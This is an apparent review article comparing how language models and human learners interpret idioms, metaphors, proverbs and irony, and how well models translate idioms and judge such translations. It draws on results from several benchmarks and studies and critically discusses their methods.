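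Other studies of people give mixed results on guessing idioms from context. Korean teenagers learning English said they guessed from context more than they used any other strategy, and those who did so tended to choose more correct meanings. But Boers, Eyckmans and Stengers found that learners were generally poor at guessing what idioms meant, even from rich contexts. A fair comparison would give learners and models the same unfamiliar idioms in the same sentences, and let both see the sentence while they answered.

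### Transfer from a stronger language

The Chinese speakers in Carrol and colleagues' study chose the right meaning for 63% of the translated Chinese idioms, about 20 percentage points more than the other groups. They also rated these phrases as more familiar than the English idioms, although they had probably not seen the translations before. Their knowledge of Chinese carried over, but not completely. The researchers had picked idioms that Chinese speakers generally know well, and the students still missed more than a third of them in translation.

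A multilingual model might similarly transfer knowledge from English, which usually makes up much of its training text. But a learner normally has a complete first language before beginning the second, while a model usually learns from text in many languages at the same time. The model's dominant language is therefore not a first language in the ordinary sense.

The main multilingual tests can't show whether English idioms mislead models. Neither MIDAS nor MIDI deliberately includes the meaning of a similar English idiom as a wrong option, so a model misled by that idiom would have to pick another option, and its error couldn't be distinguished from other errors.

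Qwen2.5 sometimes switched to Chinese when it reasoned about Arabic idioms, which shows that a model's stronger language can affect its output when it works with another. This switching doesn't show that the model gave an Arabic idiom a Chinese meaning, which would be like a learner's mistake with a false friend.

False friends would make a good test. A researcher could ask a model with weak German what *über den Berg* means and include "past one's prime" as an option. If the model chose that meaning much more often than other wrong answers, it would be making the Austrian students' mistake in the opposite direction. German idioms with exact English equivalents would show whether transfer also helps. The researcher would have to compare them with equally common German idioms that have no English equivalent, because idioms shared by several languages may also be more common in each one.

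### Opposite mistakes

Models differ most from learners when the context calls for a literal reading. A learner who tends to read idioms literally should do relatively well when "kick the bucket" refers to an actual bucket, but in MIDI, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on literal uses than on figurative ones.

Native speakers also tend to assume that an idiom is meant figuratively, but context usually corrects them. Gibbs's students wrongly rejected the literal paraphrase 51% of the time without a story, but only 8% of the time with one. The native speakers who took MIDI's test also got most of its literal questions right. The models therefore favor the figurative meaning as native speakers do, but context corrects them less often.

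At least in English, the DICE results on frequency count against enormous exposure as the explanation for this. That explanation assumes that the figurative reading gets stronger each time a reader meets the idiom, as some theories of native speakers suggest.

Models may be more like second-language learners in languages with less training data. GPT-5.2 recognised more of the literal uses in MIDI's low-resource languages than in its high-resource ones. We would expect this if models, like learners, started with literal readings and shifted towards figurative ones as they were trained on more examples of each idiom. But the medium-resource languages don't fit this pattern, and differences between the questions in each language could also explain the result.

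Learners and models sometimes misread an unfamiliar idiom without taking it literally. Some of the Austrian students thought that to "carry a torch for someone", which means to be in love with them, meant to help them or light their way. They started from the word "torch" and looked for something it might stand for. Likewise, when Gemini 2.5 Flash got a Bengali idiom wrong, it usually gave a meaning other than the literal one. Both the students and the model seem to have treated the phrases as figurative and guessed at their meanings.

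## Are metaphors, similes and proverbs hard for the same reasons?

The reasons are only partly the same. Proverbs, like idioms, are hard mainly when a model hasn't learned them, and slang probably is too. New metaphors and similes have no stored meaning, so a model has to infer one from what it knows about the things being compared. Irony and many jokes require it to work out what the speaker intends. If difficulty depended only on whether a model had stored the meaning, models would do well on common idioms and badly on new metaphors. The models of 2022 did do badly on new metaphors, but large models since then have interpreted most of them correctly.

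### Comparisons nobody has stored

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022) introduced Fig-QA, a test of new metaphors and similes, in *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*. They paid online workers to write pairs of comparisons that start alike but have opposite meanings, and asked for comparisons that would seldom appear on the internet or in books. In one pair, someone's commitment is as sturdy as oak or plywood, and the model has to decide in each case whether the person was committed.

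Liu and colleagues didn't put this to the models as a question. They measured how probable each model found the comparison *x* followed by the right interpretation, *y*, and by the wrong one, *y′*:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x, y) + P(x, y')}$$

A model's answer counted as right if this was more than one half. The largest version of GPT-3 was right 68.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and ten volunteers averaged 94.4%. RoBERTa reached 90.3%, but only after training on about 8,000 similar examples.

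The models relied heavily on how likely each interpretation was by itself. A model that always assigns a higher probability to "she was committed" will interpret the comparison to oak correctly and the comparison to plywood incorrectly. The GPT models' scores fell sharply when Liu and colleagues gave credit only for getting both halves of a pair right.

Inference also requires knowledge, but of the world rather than of a particular phrase. Liu and colleagues judged that 68% of the test items required knowledge of everyday objects, 28% required an understanding of how people react and 17% required cultural knowledge, with some overlap. One item compares a disastrous construction project to either the 1981 musical *Cats* or its 2019 film adaptation, and someone who knows nothing about the two productions can only guess the answer.

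Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, gave GPT-4 the same test and asked it directly which interpretation was better. GPT-4 got 91.3% right. On another 3.4%, it said neither option fitted, which counted as wrong. When it chose an option, it was right 94.4% of the time, the same as the volunteers, although the questions it declined may have been harder. Some of the 23-point gain over GPT-3 probably comes from asking directly instead of comparing probabilities. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because Fig-QA came out in June 2022 and GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

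Later models may have seen the answers to Fig-QA. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Llama-3.3 70B scored 89.5% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.2% on the Fig-QA development set. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's because the two models had to accept or reject one interpretation at a time.

### Interpretation or word overlap?

The large models in that study did better on metaphors than on literal versions of the same sentences. To explain why, the researchers measured how similar the two sentences in each question were, using Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B on five collections.

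| Collection | Accuracy, metaphor | Accuracy, literal version | Distance, metaphor | Distance, literal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |

The researchers conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does. The first four collections fit this conclusion well, since the metaphor scores fall as the distance grows. But Meta4XNLI has the longest sentences and by far the largest distances, and Qwen2.5-72B still did better on it than on Fig-QA or FLUTE. The five collections also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether the conclusion is right.

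The literal versions, written by another model, Command R+, also had faults. It sometimes changed the meaning, as when Chanel's "muse" became someone who had worked as a model, or left in a metaphor, such as a "sharp" mind.

On Fig-QA, all four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did better on the literal versions, while all three larger ones did worse. Llama-3 8B rose from 76.2% to 81.6%, for example, while Llama-3.3 70B fell from 89.5% to 85.5%. Every model read the same rewritten sentences, so faults in them can't explain why the small models improved. By rewriting the sentences, Command R+ had in effect interpreted the comparisons for the models. The researchers don't discuss this pattern, but it is some of the better evidence that new figurative wording is harder than plain wording for a small model. It also fits the gains that Qwen3 models made on Fig-QA when they thought before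 answering.

Besides overlap between question and answer, a model may use familiar word associations as a shortcut. According to *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025), Wachowiak and Gromann found in 2023 that a model's interpretation can follow a strongly associated "trigger word" instead of the context. A test in which the model writes its own interpretation removes the overlap, but familiar associations can still influence what it writes.

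### Metaphors from poems

Ichien and colleagues tested GPT-4 and 39 American psychology students on 55 metaphors from Serbian poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They used English translations in a simple form, such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre". GPT-4 and the students wrote interpretations, which three raters who didn't know that an AI was involved scored from 0 to 2. GPT-4's average score was higher than any student's.

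The researchers checked whether the metaphors were in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 responded that it could analyse 14 of the original poems, but it couldn't fill in the missing lines of any of them. The English wording of 19 of the metaphors had appeared online before 2022, and GPT-4's lead over the students was no larger on those. The evidence for that lead is modest (p = 0.045). The students were working for course credit, and the raters may have favoured GPT-4's answers for their polished sentences.

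When researchers reversed metaphors, changing "a man is a butterfly" to "a butterfly is a man", for example, students interpreted them as if they were in their original order half the time. GPT-4 did so 56% of the time, mostly with the same metaphors. This looks like a sensible attempt to work out what someone could have meant, though word associations could explain some of it, since the words are the same in either order.

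GPT-4 also interpreted eight short English poems, six of them unpublished. A poet and editor who didn't know where the interpretations came from graded seven as excellent and one as good, but found them "without any flair at all" and eventually suspected that an AI had written them. The poet had written three of the poems and was therefore well placed to judge whether GPT-4 had understood those three.

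None of this shows that GPT-4 can interpret a wholly unfamiliar idea. "Love is radiance", one of the Serbian metaphors, may be new as a sentence, but writers have connected love with light for centuries. Ichien and colleagues acknowledge that the online workers' comparisons in Fig-QA are also unlikely to be entirely original. A model could have learned many such connections without storing the particular sentence. That still differs from storing an idiom, because the model has to choose the right connection and apply it.

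Invented idioms separate the two more clearly. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) made up ten expressions, including "to wink at Pringles", and defined each one in the prompt. GPT-4o then correctly interpreted new uses of all ten. It could not have remembered the expressions, and nobody could have inferred their meanings from the words. The sample is small, but the result suggests that when a model fails on an unknown idiom, it often lacks only the definition.

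### Similes and proverbs across languages

*Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models* (Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues, 2024) compares how the same models handle similes and idioms. The similes are mostly new comparisons. The idioms are mainly proverbs and sayings, such as "fair exchange is no robbery", so the results apply more to proverbs than to phrases like "kick the bucket". In both tests, the model chooses between two answers.

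The overall averages for the simile and proverb tests aren't comparable, because only the simile test includes Javanese, Kannada and Sundanese, and only the proverb test includes German, Russian and Chinese. Both include English, Indonesian and Persian, so the next table gives averages over those three, first with a plain question and then with a prompt containing one worked example and a request for a chain of thought.

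| Model | Similes, plain | Similes, chain of thought | Proverbs, plain | Proverbs, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 60.6% | 69.1% | 87.3% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.0% | 90.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90.1% | 88.4% | 93.9% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 89.5% | 90.6% | 94.7% | 95.5% |

Qwen2-7B was not far above guessing on the similes but got most of the proverbs right, which is close to what the storage explanation predicts for a small model. For the two strongest models in the table, the gap was only about four or five points. Even that gap may have little to do with storage, because each proverb appeared in a short conversation while each simile stood alone.

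The chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4o mini's simile score by 20 points but did not improve its proverb score. We would expect this if reasoning helps with inference but not with recall. However, the chain-of-thought prompt also included a worked example, which the plain prompt lacked, and GPT-4o mini's low starting score suggests that the plain prompt may not have made the task clear. The example alone could have produced part of the gain.

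Khoshtab and colleagues also tried translating the similes into English, which helped GPT-3.5 considerably but helped Gemini 1.5 Flash in only some languages. Translation made Gemini slightly worse on proverbs. Having GPT-3.5 invent a dialogue around each simile worked less well than a chain of thought in six of seven languages. Reasoning is of limited use to a model that has trouble with the language itself. In Kannada, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 52.5% on similes with the plain prompt and 57.6% with a chain of thought.

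The researchers consider the proverb test close to saturated for the strongest models in many languages. When they made 60 of the Persian items harder by using the literal meaning as the wrong answer, GPT-4o mini got about four more of them wrong.

Models may have to learn each proverb separately rather than learn a general skill of interpreting proverbs. Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the meanings of 800 Arabic proverbs, then tested them on different ones. Average accuracy didn't change. If interpreting proverbs were a general skill, the training should have helped, but it was brief and might not have taught such a skill anyway.

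Training on explanations of Arabic poems raised accuracy on 150 Egyptian idioms by an average of 2.3 points, while training on Arabic grammar and language questions lowered it by 2.4. Attia and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to non-literal meaning carries over from one kind of figurative language to another. The evidence is thin because one model, Llama-3.1 8B, gained nearly seven points and accounts for most of the effect. The study also made 15 such comparisons, so one result at this level (p = 0.021) could easily be chance. Training on facts about Arab culture didn't reliably help with idioms or proverbs.

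### Similar ratings, different patterns

A model can give the right answer about a phrase and still relate it to other phrases differently than people do. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences using 240 sentences, half of them sensible and half altered so that they lost their intended meaning. The sentences covered ordinary statements, idioms, emotion, humour, sarcasm and Gen Z slang. The slang sentences included the sensible "This food is gas" and the altered "The gas is food".

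The researchers had 211 students and four models rate the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic, loud or concerning. They first compared the average ratings for each category. Then they calculated how far apart every two sentences *i* and *j* were, using their ratings *r* on all 40 questions:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{40} (r_{ik} - r_{jk})^2}$$

If someone gives two sentences identical ratings, the distance between the sentences is zero. Correlating the students' distances with a model's shows whether the students and the model group the sentences the same way.

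GPT-4's average ratings correlated with the students' at 0.76, but its distances correlated at only 0.64. For Mistral 7B the figures were 0.69 and 0.49, and for Gemma 2 9B they were 0.71 and 0.65. The gap between models and people was most persistent for idioms and slang. Bollepally and colleagues take this as a sign that models give too much weight to an idiom's literal form.

Their data don't show that. Both comparisons use the same ratings, and neither examines a model's internal numbers. The first comparison is easier to do well on because averaging 20 sentences evens out a model's odd answers about particular ones. It is unclear how far short GPT-4 fell, because the researchers report the agreement on distances between two halves of the student group as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. Many of the questions also have little to do with meaning. A model could know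 exactly what "bite the bullet" means and still differ from an 18-year-old student about how relevant it is "to you".

The slang results do suggest missing knowledge. The correlation of distances for slang rose from 0.43 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.69 in Gemma 4 31B. The two models are nearly the same size, so newer training data is a more likely reason than scale, although the researchers didn't test this.

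### What the speaker means

When someone looks at a ruined dinner and says "Wonderful", the word has its ordinary meaning, but the listener has to recognise that the speaker doesn't believe it. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this by proposing that people expect one another to cooperate in conversation, for instance by being truthful and relevant. When a speaker openly breaks one of these expectations, the listener looks for something else the speaker could mean.

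Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models a summary of Grice's theory in the prompt and told them to reason with it. They used 520 English questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite deceit and remarks that break Grice's rules. Accuracy rose in every model, by up to 9.6 points, and improved most on irony. GPT-4o, which was worse than people at irony with ordinary prompts, matched them when given the theory. Irony may have had more room for improvement, but the result also makes sense if models often fail to take the speaker into account at all. The summary gives models reason to expect that people mean something other than what they say, but no information about any particular remark.

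*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) provides the newest results. It tests eight models, including two released in 2026, in English and Chinese. Some questions use short scenarios written for the test, and others use longer exchanges from television comedies. The table shows English scores with plain prompts and the models' built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

| Model | Metaphor, written | Irony, written | Humour, written | Irony, television | Humour, television |
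|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.3% | 97.3% | 100% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.0% | 80.0% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 77.3% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 78.3% | 65.3% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 26.7% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash has almost no trouble with metaphor or irony here. The other three models score 8 to 13 points lower on irony than on metaphor, although the irony questions have one fewer answer option. Each column rests on only 20 to 25 questions, so a ten-point gap is a difference of two or three questions. The humour questions ask for the right ending to a joke, and Llama-3.3 70B scored close to chance on the jokes from television. The correct ending to those jokes is the one the scriptwriters chose, so the task may partly measure taste.

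On the television dialogues, the models made more literal misreadings than native speakers did. Prompting them to think about the speaker's beliefs and intentions reduced the share of errors that were literal, while an ordinary chain of thought raised it slightly. Kou and colleagues similarly found that reasoning made models take "some" more literally.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error with idioms, missing the literal uses. The models and questions differ, but both errors could come from defaulting to the usual meaning of a string of words, which is figurative for an idiom and literal for a remark like "Wonderful".

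## Can a model that knows an idiom also translate it and use it?

A model that knows an idiom can't reliably translate it or use it. It may pick the right meaning from a list but still translate the idiom word for word or put the wrong idiom in a sentence. Both tasks require knowledge that a definition leaves out, such as which idioms exist in the other language or what attitude a phrase conveys. Judging a translation or a sentence requires much the same knowledge, so many of the automatic scores in this research are also unreliable.

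### Three ways to translate "when pigs fly"

*The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) gives two French translations of "He will finally pay you back when pigs fly". One is word for word, and the other uses a French idiom about hens growing teeth. A translator could also drop the image and say that he will never pay you back.

| Method | French | What the translator must know |
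|---|---|---|
| Word for word | *quand les cochons voleront* | The words |
| Paraphrase | *il ne te remboursera jamais* | The words and the idiom's meaning |
| Equivalent idiom | *quand les poules auront des dents* | The words, the meaning and a French idiom that shares it |

The word-for-word French version does fairly well here, because French readers also know that pigs don't fly. The paraphrase is accurate but loses the joke, and only the French idiom keeps both the meaning and the tone. Word-for-word translation usually does worse than this. For example, it turns "That name doesn't ring a bell" into a Spanish sentence about a name that doesn't play a bell.

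The translation models that Dankers and colleagues studied in 2022 mostly translated idioms word for word. A language model that knows what "when pigs fly" means can state that meaning in plain French, but to use an equivalent French idiom it also has to recall the right one.

### Finding an equivalent idiom

*G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise an equivalent idiom in another language. The model gets an idiom in one language and picks its equivalent from four options in another. For a Chinese idiom about keeping one's mouth shut, for example, the right answer could be the French *tenir sa langue* ("hold one's tongue"). The wrong options are a word-for-word translation, an idiom that shares a word with that translation, and an idiom that suits the situation but means the opposite.

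On multiple-choice questions across 30 language combinations, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 65% and Claude 4.5 Haiku 51%, where guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% when it answered directly and 61% when it reasoned first. Choosing the word-for-word translation was one of the main errors, especially when the options were in a language with less digital text.

Part of the shortfall comes from the answer key. A program paired the idioms by comparing their English definitions in Wiktionary. Three language models checked samples from most of the language pairs and rated 68.5% of the matches as fully equivalent and another 24% as partly equivalent. By those ratings, about 8% of the questions have no right answer, and in others the answer marked correct is only a loose match.

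Producing an equivalent is harder than recognising one. In *FFE-Hallu*, six models had to supply a Persian equivalent for each of 200 English idioms and proverbs, and native speakers checked the results.

| Model | Right idiom | Real idiom, wrong meaning | Literal or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 12% | 56% |
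| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 7.5% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 1.5% | 94% |

The last column, which the paper labels "hallucinated", combines two different failures. It would include both a word-for-word translation of "when pigs fly" and a made-up Persian proverb. Neither failure means that the model misunderstood the English. GPT-4.1 did about as well here as when it had to find a Persian idiom for a Persian definition (60%), which suggests that its main difficulty was recalling Persian idioms.

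### Chinese idioms in ordinary text

*Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* accepts a good paraphrase, as most people who need a translation would. The researchers took 200 short texts containing idioms from news sites, the wider web, Wikipedia and the social network Weibo. Five older systems, including GPT-4 and Google Translate, translated half of the texts into English, and four newer ones, including GPT-4o, translated the other half. Native Chinese speakers found errors in 452 of the 900 translations. The table shows the four most common types of error.

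| Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 128 | Questions that bring trouble on yourself instead bring "them" problems |
| Partial translation | 105 | Extremely evil crimes become merely "evil crimes" |
| Literal translation | 90 | A dying man who had lived in poverty says he has "no merits" |
| No translation | 74 | A snake on a plane is no longer an unwelcome passenger |

The remaining errors were unnatural wording, additions, repetitions and combinations of errors. The counts are rough because the checkers chose the same category as the researchers only 66% of the time in a sample of 100.

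GPT-4 did best, with errors in 28% of its translations. More than 80% of its translations of news texts were good, but only about half of its translations of texts from the wider web were. These figures are based on 25 texts each. The weaker systems made more basic errors. Google Translate translated 36% of the Weibo idioms literally, and mT0, an older multilingual model, left out at least 40% of the idioms from Wikipedia.

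Some of these errors don't mean that the idiom was unfamiliar to the system. The translation "evil crimes", for example, keeps most of the phrase's meaning but loses its intensity. But the checkers gave the highest severity rating to more than 40% of each newer model's errors. The study didn't score the rest of each text in the same way, so it can't show whether the idioms were harder to translate than the words around them.

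The researchers also tested whether rare idioms are harder to translate. They counted how often each idiom appeared in older text from the same kind of source, then sorted the idioms into four frequency groups and a fifth for those that never appeared. Frequency didn't predict translation quality. In the web texts, for example, GPT-4 translated all the medium-frequency idioms well but only 60% of those in the groups just above and below. Each group had five texts per source, so the difference was only two translations. On Weibo, nearly all the older systems did best with the idioms that never appeared in the older posts. Those idioms could easily have appeared elsewhere in the systems' training data, so the result is only weak evidence against rarity as an explanation.

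### Choosing an idiom that fits

*Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared knowing an idiom with using it. The researchers tested 22 models, the newest from 2025, on English proverbs, Arabic proverbs and Kinayat, their own collection of 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms. To test understanding, they had the models choose between a right and a wrong explanation. Average accuracy was 90.9% for the English proverbs, 86.6% for the Arabic ones and 76.3% for the Egyptian idioms.

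The paper gives the gaps as 4.29% and 10.28%, but these are percentage points. The gaps don't isolate the effect of language or dialect, because the three collections contain different sayings. The Egyptian idioms come from a book published in 1949, and some may no longer be used.

To test use, Attia and colleagues kept 150 of the more familiar idioms. The model reads a sentence in Egyptian Arabic and chooses which of two idioms belongs in it. GPT-4.1 drafted the sentences, and a native speaker revised or replaced about half. The table compares scores on this task with scores on questions about the meanings of the same idioms, asked without and with the sentence.

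| Model | Fitting use | Meaning | Meaning, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.3% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 75.3% | 84.7% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
| Average of 22 models | 64.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% |

On average, the models were 14.07 points less accurate at using idioms than at understanding them. Adding the sentence to the question about meaning raised accuracy on that question by 10.66 points, but this doesn't improve the models' use of idioms.

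Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better than Aya-Expanse on meanings but 12 points worse on use, so someone choosing a model to write with idioms would have picked the worse one from a test of meanings alone. The average gap between meaning and use is harder to interpret. The wrong answers in the meaning test may have been easier to rule out, because GPT-4.1 wrote them, whereas a person chose the wrong idioms in the use test to be plausible. Attia and colleagues give no human score for the questions about use, and a few of the sentences might suit either idiom.

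A short definition can leave out the attitude an idiom expresses. "Thrifty" and "stingy" describe similar behaviour, but only "thrifty" is a compliment, and idioms differ in the same way. Three native speakers labelled the 150 idioms positive, negative or neutral, and all three agreed on 104. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched their labels on 85.6% of those 104. When the models labelled an idiom's explanation instead of the idiom itself, their accuracy was 22 points higher on average. So they could often recognise the attitude when given the meaning, but didn't associate it with the idiom.

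### Invented idioms

A model asked to produce an idiom can also invent one. *FFE-Hallu* gave models definitions and asked for the matching Persian idiom or proverb. One definition described a person who feels superior to others, and the right answer compares that person to a thread spun separately from the rest. One model answered "a mouse in a haystack", which isn't a Persian idiom.

The models failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a real expression with the wrong meaning 35% of the time and a literal or non-existent one 15% of the time. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 23.5% and 69.5%. Someone learning Persian could catch the first kind of mistake by looking up the expression in a dictionary. But dictionaries leave out some real idioms, so a learner who can't find an expression may not be able to tell whether the model invented it.

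The benchmark also tests whether models can spot 200 fake proverbs. Some change one word of a real proverb, such as replacing "moon" with "sun" in "the moon won't stay behind the clouds". Others reverse a proverb's logic, as in "a foolish friend is better than a wise enemy", or imitate the style of Persian proverbs. Averaged over two wordings of the question, GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fakes as real, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62% and Gemma 3 27B 83%.

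The wording mattered most for DeepSeek-V3, which accepted 3.5% of the fakes when asked whether they were real and 63% when asked whether they were fake. Every expression in this part of the test is fake, so a model that always answered "no" would accept none of them on the first question and all of them on the second. DeepSeek-V3's scores seem to reflect a tendency to answer "no" more than knowledge of Persian. (The paper's appendix labels the two questions the other way round. If that labelling is right, the tendency is to answer "yes".) The test also doesn't measure how often a model that rejects the fakes would reject genuine idioms.

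### What supplying the meaning fixes

If a model fails only because it doesn't know an idiom, telling it the meaning should help. Kim and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-32B and Aya-Expanse-32B, using Korean and Turkish idioms whose meanings the models had got wrong in all three versions of the multiple-choice question. The models wrote example sentences with and without being told the meaning, and GPT-4o scored the sentences from 1 to 3. Both models scored higher in both languages when given the meaning.

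That was how Aya-Expanse went from writing about a woman stepping around snow to writing about a child learning to walk. But the experiment used only idioms the models didn't know, so it can't explain why GPT-4o picks the wrong idiom for a sentence even though it usually knows what the idioms mean.

The translation experiment compared English translations that used idiom meanings written by GPT-4o with translations that used the meanings in MIDAS. The MIDAS meanings led to better translations, which shows that an accurate definition is better than a model's attempt at one. The experiment didn't include translations made without a meaning, so it doesn't show how much having a definition helps.

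In both experiments, GPT-4o was given the idiom's MIDAS definition when it scored the results. This could favour output that repeats the definition, so a translation that copies its wording could be rated as accurate even if it reads awkwardly.

### Why a model that doesn't know an idiom can't judge it

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the meanings because it was a poor judge without them. They compared its scores with those of human judges using Kendall's tau, which measures how far two judges agree on the order of a set of items. For *n* items without ties, it is:

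$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*C* is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and a tau near 0 means that knowing one judge's order barely helps to predict the other's.

| What GPT-4o judged | Without the meaning | With the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentences | 0.118 | 0.739 |
| Translations | 0.403 | 0.615 |

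To judge the sentence about the woman in the snow, GPT-4o has to compare the idiom's actual meaning with its apparent meaning there. If it hasn't learned the idiom, its best clue to the actual meaning is the sentence it is judging. That sentence is fluent, and stepping quietly is a reasonable guess for a phrase about walking and feet, so GPT-4o makes the same mistake as the writer and accepts the usage as correct.

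Not knowing an idiom's meaning is probably less of a problem when judging translations, because some errors are still visible. If an English translation mentions eating rice cake while lying down, the judge can see that it is literal without knowing that the Korean idiom describes an easy task.

Letting a model search the web doesn't fully solve the problem. The judges in *FFE-Hallu*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could do this but agreed with the human labels only 58% to 79% of the time. They did especially badly on Qwen3-235B's translations. Human annotators had labelled 94% of these literal or invented, so a judge that gave every translation that label would have agreed with them 94% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed 59% of the time, partly because it often mistook a non-existent expression for a real one with the wrong meaning.

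Programs built to score translations also perform poorly on idioms. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, the best of eight measures correlated at 0.48 with the human severity ratings, and it needed a human translation to compare against. Without one, no measure exceeded about 0.15 on whole texts. GPT-4o did better at simply sorting good translations from bad, with an average F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.38 for calling every translation good. When it reasoned step by step, its score fell to 0.60 because it accepted more bad translations. Qwen2.5-32B reached 0.68 after training on 450 of the human judgements.

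Marmonier and colleagues tested 21 scoring systems that work without a human translation, 11 of them purpose-built and 10 of them general language models. Each system scored literal and idiomatic translations of English sentences, including the one about pigs. For the systems that give higher scores to better translations, the researchers divided the average score for the literal versions by the average for the idiomatic ones:

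$$PR = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{literal}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{idiomatic}}}$$

The ratio is inverted for systems that count errors, so a result above 1 always means that the system prefers the literal version. In French, CometKiwi, a scoring system from 2022, had a ratio of 1.22, while Gemma 4 31B, a general model from 2026, had a ratio of 0.47. Only Gemma 4 31B and the two larger versions of Google's MetricX-24 consistently preferred the idiomatic translations in all nine target languages. Anyone who relied on one of the other systems could end up rewarding a literal French translation of "when pigs fly" over the equivalent French idiom, "when hens have teeth".

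Knowledge of the target language's idioms seems to matter here too. A smaller Gemma 4 model, E4B, preferred the idiomatic versions in every language except Greek, which has the least digital text of the nine. It favoured the literal versions in Greek, with a ratio of 1.44, which rose to 1.74 when the model reasoned first.

MetricX-24 did well in this test but poorly on the Chinese translations. The two tests differ in direction, with one using translations from English and the other translations into English, and in the kinds of errors they contain. Marmonier and colleagues compared a good idiomatic translation with a fully literal one, whereas only a fifth of the errors in the Chinese study were literal translations. A metric can penalize literal translations of idioms and still miss a translation that reads naturally but gets the idiom wrong.
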